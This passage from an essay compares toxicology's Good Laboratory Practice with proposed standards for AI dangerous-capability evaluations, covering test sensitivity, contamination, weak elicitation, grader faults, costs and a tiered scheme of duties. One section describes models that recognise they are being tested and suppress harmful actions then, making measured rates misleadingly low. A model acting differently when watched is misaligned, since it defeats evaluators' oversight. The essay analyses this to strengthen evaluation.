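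The academic results did not bring agreement either. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 commentary, reports effects at the lowest dose in the brain, prostate, ovary, heart and other organs. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* emphasises that the core study found no consistent low-dose effects even though its positive control worked. Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, go further and consider even the highest dose free of adverse effects. Of these three researchers, one works for the plastics maker Covestro and two work for a consulting firm.

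Regulators also disagree. EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* notes that the European Commission had asked the agency to consider the programme's data. In 2023, EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. Badding and colleagues report that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still see no significant risk at current intakes, which they put below 0.5 micrograms. That upper figure is 2,500 times EFSA's limit.

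CLARITY-BPA had no comparison group of rats raised and dosed without GLP, so it doesn't show that GLP improves reliability. It does show that scientists can share well-documented animals and doses and still disagree about safety. Much of the disagreement was over which measurements count. According to the 2023 commentary, the European Medicines Agency cited the programme as evidence that BPA does not affect Th17 immune cells, although nobody in the programme had measured them.

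### Good records of an insensitive test

Suppose one in five models that reach an evaluator really can carry out a dangerous task. A sensitive test flags 90% of these models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

An insensitive test with the same false alarm rate flags only 20% of the dangerous models. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 17%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. Both tests could have a signed protocol, a complete log and a clean audit.

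The virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied had this weakness. Only a harder version showed a difference between the two models, and no one could have learned from the original test's logs that it had missed one.

The older model that the review board asked Model A's evaluator to run is a kind of positive control, and it should score close to the limit. With the limit at 25%, a reference model known to solve about 35% of the exercises is a demanding check. A reference model that solves 90% would score above the limit even in a badly run test, so its success would reveal little about how well the test was run.

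Four faults can make an AI evaluation invalid even though its records are accurate:

| Fault | What a protocol reviewer could catch | What the records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated test items: the model saw the solutions in training | Exercises with published solutions | Perhaps a suspiciously quick answer, but not what was in the training data |
| Weak elicitation | Too little time, poor tools, no reference model | What the team tried, but not what would have worked |
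| Faulty grader | A grader that nobody has tested against human judgement | Most errors, if someone regrades the saved answers |
| Model recognises the test | Unrealistic tasks that give the test away | Only what the model wrote about it |

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If 15 of Model A's 60 exercises had leaked and it solved 80% of those but 20% of the rest, it would score 35% and trigger safeguards it didn't need. In a test of dangerous skills, overstating capability is the less harmful error. But in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, contamination could make an unsafe model look safe. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private, and a reviewer can check that they are before testing starts.

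Record-keeping rules help most with faulty graders, because anyone who has the saved answers can grade them again. Kirgis and colleagues also used saved logs to find the faulty airline tasks. But regrading would not reveal if an evaluator chose tasks because software could grade them easily. The network warns that automation can steer evaluators towards what a machine can score and away from what they wanted to measure. A reviewer might notice this problem in the protocol.

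Weak elicitation is the most worrying of these faults in a dangerous-capability test, because a developer may be happy to leave it undetected. A reviewer can insist on more effort, but can't know in advance which prompt will work. Comparing several evaluators' results on the same model is a better safeguard.

Models that recognise tests are the hardest case. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 5%, and if it recognises nine in ten, they will measure 1%. The network asks evaluators to report any remarks in which a model says it is being tested. It also warns that the absence of such remarks proves little, and describes measuring unspoken recognition as an open research problem. No record-keeping rule can solve this problem, because the log may never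 show whether the model recognised the test.

### What the rules cost and save

Discussions of GLP's cost often mix the cost of the paperwork with that of the study itself. Tyl describes the multi-generation studies that regulators require as very expensive. The mouse study used nine groups of 28 males and 28 females in each of two generations, or about 1,000 breeding animals. Most of that expense would remain without GLP. McCarty and colleagues mention the objection that strict GLP would be prohibitively expensive for universities, but they don't say how much it would add. In the monitoring trials, extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much as the lighter kind, which gives a partial figure for the cost of GCP.

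Against these costs, the OECD estimates that mutual acceptance of data saves more than 309 million euros a year. An AI evaluator that adopted GLP alone would take on the costs but save nothing until other governments agreed to accept its results. One reason OECD countries gave for their 1981 agreement was to make better use of scarce test facilities and specialist staff. The same reason applies to AI evaluation, where both are also scarce.

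A rough budget for Model A shows where the money would go. The figures are invented, in working days, and include the reviewers' time.

| Duty | New test | Same test on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Write and register the protocol | 4 | 0.5 |
| Independent review | 7 | 0.5 |
| Set up and check the logs and grader | 4 | 0.5 |
| Read 59 random logs at 15 minutes each | 2 | 2 |
| Check the report and archive the records | 3 | 1 |
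| Total for these duties | 20 | 4.5 |
| The rest of the evaluation | 100 | 10 |

The duties add 20% to the cost of the new test but 45% to the cost of the repeat, even though the repeat requires far fewer days of extra work. Reading logs takes up nearly half of those days. For routine repeats, an evaluator could therefore have software search every log and a person read only a small random sample, and reserve the full 59 days of extra work for tests that could settle a release decision.

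Compliance would burden small evaluators most. One full-time quality assurance officer is 2% of the staff of a 50-person organisation but 20% of a team of five. Several small evaluators could share an officer or check one another's studies, as long as they were not competing for the same contract. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators often lack resources and calls it an open question what they should do first. It would be sensible to start by saving logs and writing protocols before seeing results, since neither can be done afterwards, and to hire an auditor later.

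Protocol review is also hard to fit into a fast release schedule. The review board took ten working days to review the protocol for Model A, half of the four weeks before release. The team can avoid most of that delay by writing exercises while the board reads the protocol, though it may then have to rewrite some of them.

Developers also update models after release. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept that repeating a full evaluation after every update could be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to define what developers should monitor continuously, what they should test periodically, and which changes require a formal reassessment. For Model A, a reworded system prompt might require repeating ten exercises, while new weights might require repeating all 60. The developer should set these rules before it knows what the update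 will change.

Whether AI standards are worth their cost is unknown. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how these standards affect innovation and trust. Lane suggests comparing groups affected by a standard with similar unaffected groups, which can be fairly cheap where the data already exist. Standards can also do harm, for instance when a government uses them to keep foreign products out.

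### Do rules freeze immature methods?

A standard normally describes a method that different laboratories can apply with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI has few such methods. Identical inputs can produce different outputs, small changes in the data can sharply lower a model's score, and benchmarks often reward superficial pattern-matching. If a government made today's tests compulsory, evaluators might have to keep using them long after better ones existed.

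Toxicology has had this problem. In 1996, the US Congress ordered new tests for chemicals that disrupt hormones, to be in use by 2000. Myers and colleagues complained in 2008 that the tests were still not in use. They found that the procedures EPA announced in 2009 still relied heavily on traditional methods. An AI test that stayed compulsory for 13 years would be worthless for most of that time, and even two years may be too long if nearly every new model gets full marks.

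Defenders of GLP reply that critics are blaming the wrong rules, because the methods are in separate test guidelines. McCarty and colleagues point out that laboratories often apply GLP to novel research. The OECD has also amended the test guidelines almost every year, and since 2018 a specialist committee has been able to do so without going back to the OECD's governing Council. Tyl adds that nearly all the new measurements in current guidelines began in exploratory research, before several laboratories checked them.

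Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI. A general standard would cover the process, such as keeping logs, reporting uncertainty and explaining changes. Shorter documents for each field would set the tests and limits, which experts could revise without reopening the general standard. They also suggest defining reproducibility as a stable measured result, because identical outputs are often unrealistic to require. Under a standard like this, Model A's evaluator would have to state how much the model's score varies between runs, but could replace all 60 exercises next year.

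This reply is mostly convincing, but process rules can still hold back new methods indirectly. Researchers usually develop a new method in a small laboratory that can't afford full compliance. If regulators then ignore or heavily discount non-compliant studies, they will keep relying on the old methods whether or not the new ones are better. Myers and colleagues said essentially this had happened with BPA. An AI regulator should therefore read non-compliant studies too and judge how credible each one is.

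Complete records matter most when a study finds danger. One complete log of a model breaking into a real company's network can prove that it can do so, even if nobody registered a protocol. A claim that a model can't do this needs much more support, because weak elicitation or poorly chosen tasks could make a capable model fail.

### Matching the duties to the claim

Under a proportionate scheme, exploratory researchers would have few duties, and anyone whose test could settle a release decision would have the most. Each row below adds to the duties in the row above.

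| Kind of work | Protocol | Independent review | Records | Checking | Reporting and storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | A dated note, before the work starts, that it is exploratory | None | Full logs, model version and settings | None required | Call the findings exploratory; keep logs for two years |
| Published safety claim | Register it; keep tuning and final items separate | One outside specialist | Grader's decisions, and a list of changes with reasons | Someone outside the study team reads a random sample of logs | Score with its interval, protocol changes and conflicts; keep logs until five years after the model retires |
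| Test that decides a release | State the chance of missing a dangerous model; include a reference model near the limit | Quality review board, or its standing approval for a repeated test | Hashes held outside the team, and the developer's count of requests | An outsider compares the report with the logs and regrades a sample | Any objections from the board; a second copy of the logs elsewhere, and guaranteed later access to the model |

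Regardless of row, studies with volunteers would also need ethics review, and tests that could reach real computer systems would need an outside monitor.

The scheme depends on developers labelling their tests honestly. A developer could run ten tests, publish the three with reassuring scores and call the other seven exploratory. The dated note makes that harder, because the developer has to choose the label before seeing the result. FDA prevents the same abuse by making companies submit their exempt studies along with the rest. An AI developer should give whoever reviews the release a list of every exploratory test of the model and its result.

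A developer might also claim that no single test decided the release. The strictest duties should therefore apply to any test that the developer names in its safety policy or cites as a reason for releasing the model with fewer safeguards.

Exploratory work will sometimes turn up something alarming. If a researcher informally trying out prompts gets Model A to break into a defended network, they should tell the developer that day and not wait for a protocol. The developer should then hold the release while a second team tries to repeat the result under the stricter rules. If the second team fails, it should publish the original log next to its own, because the first researcher may have found a better prompt.
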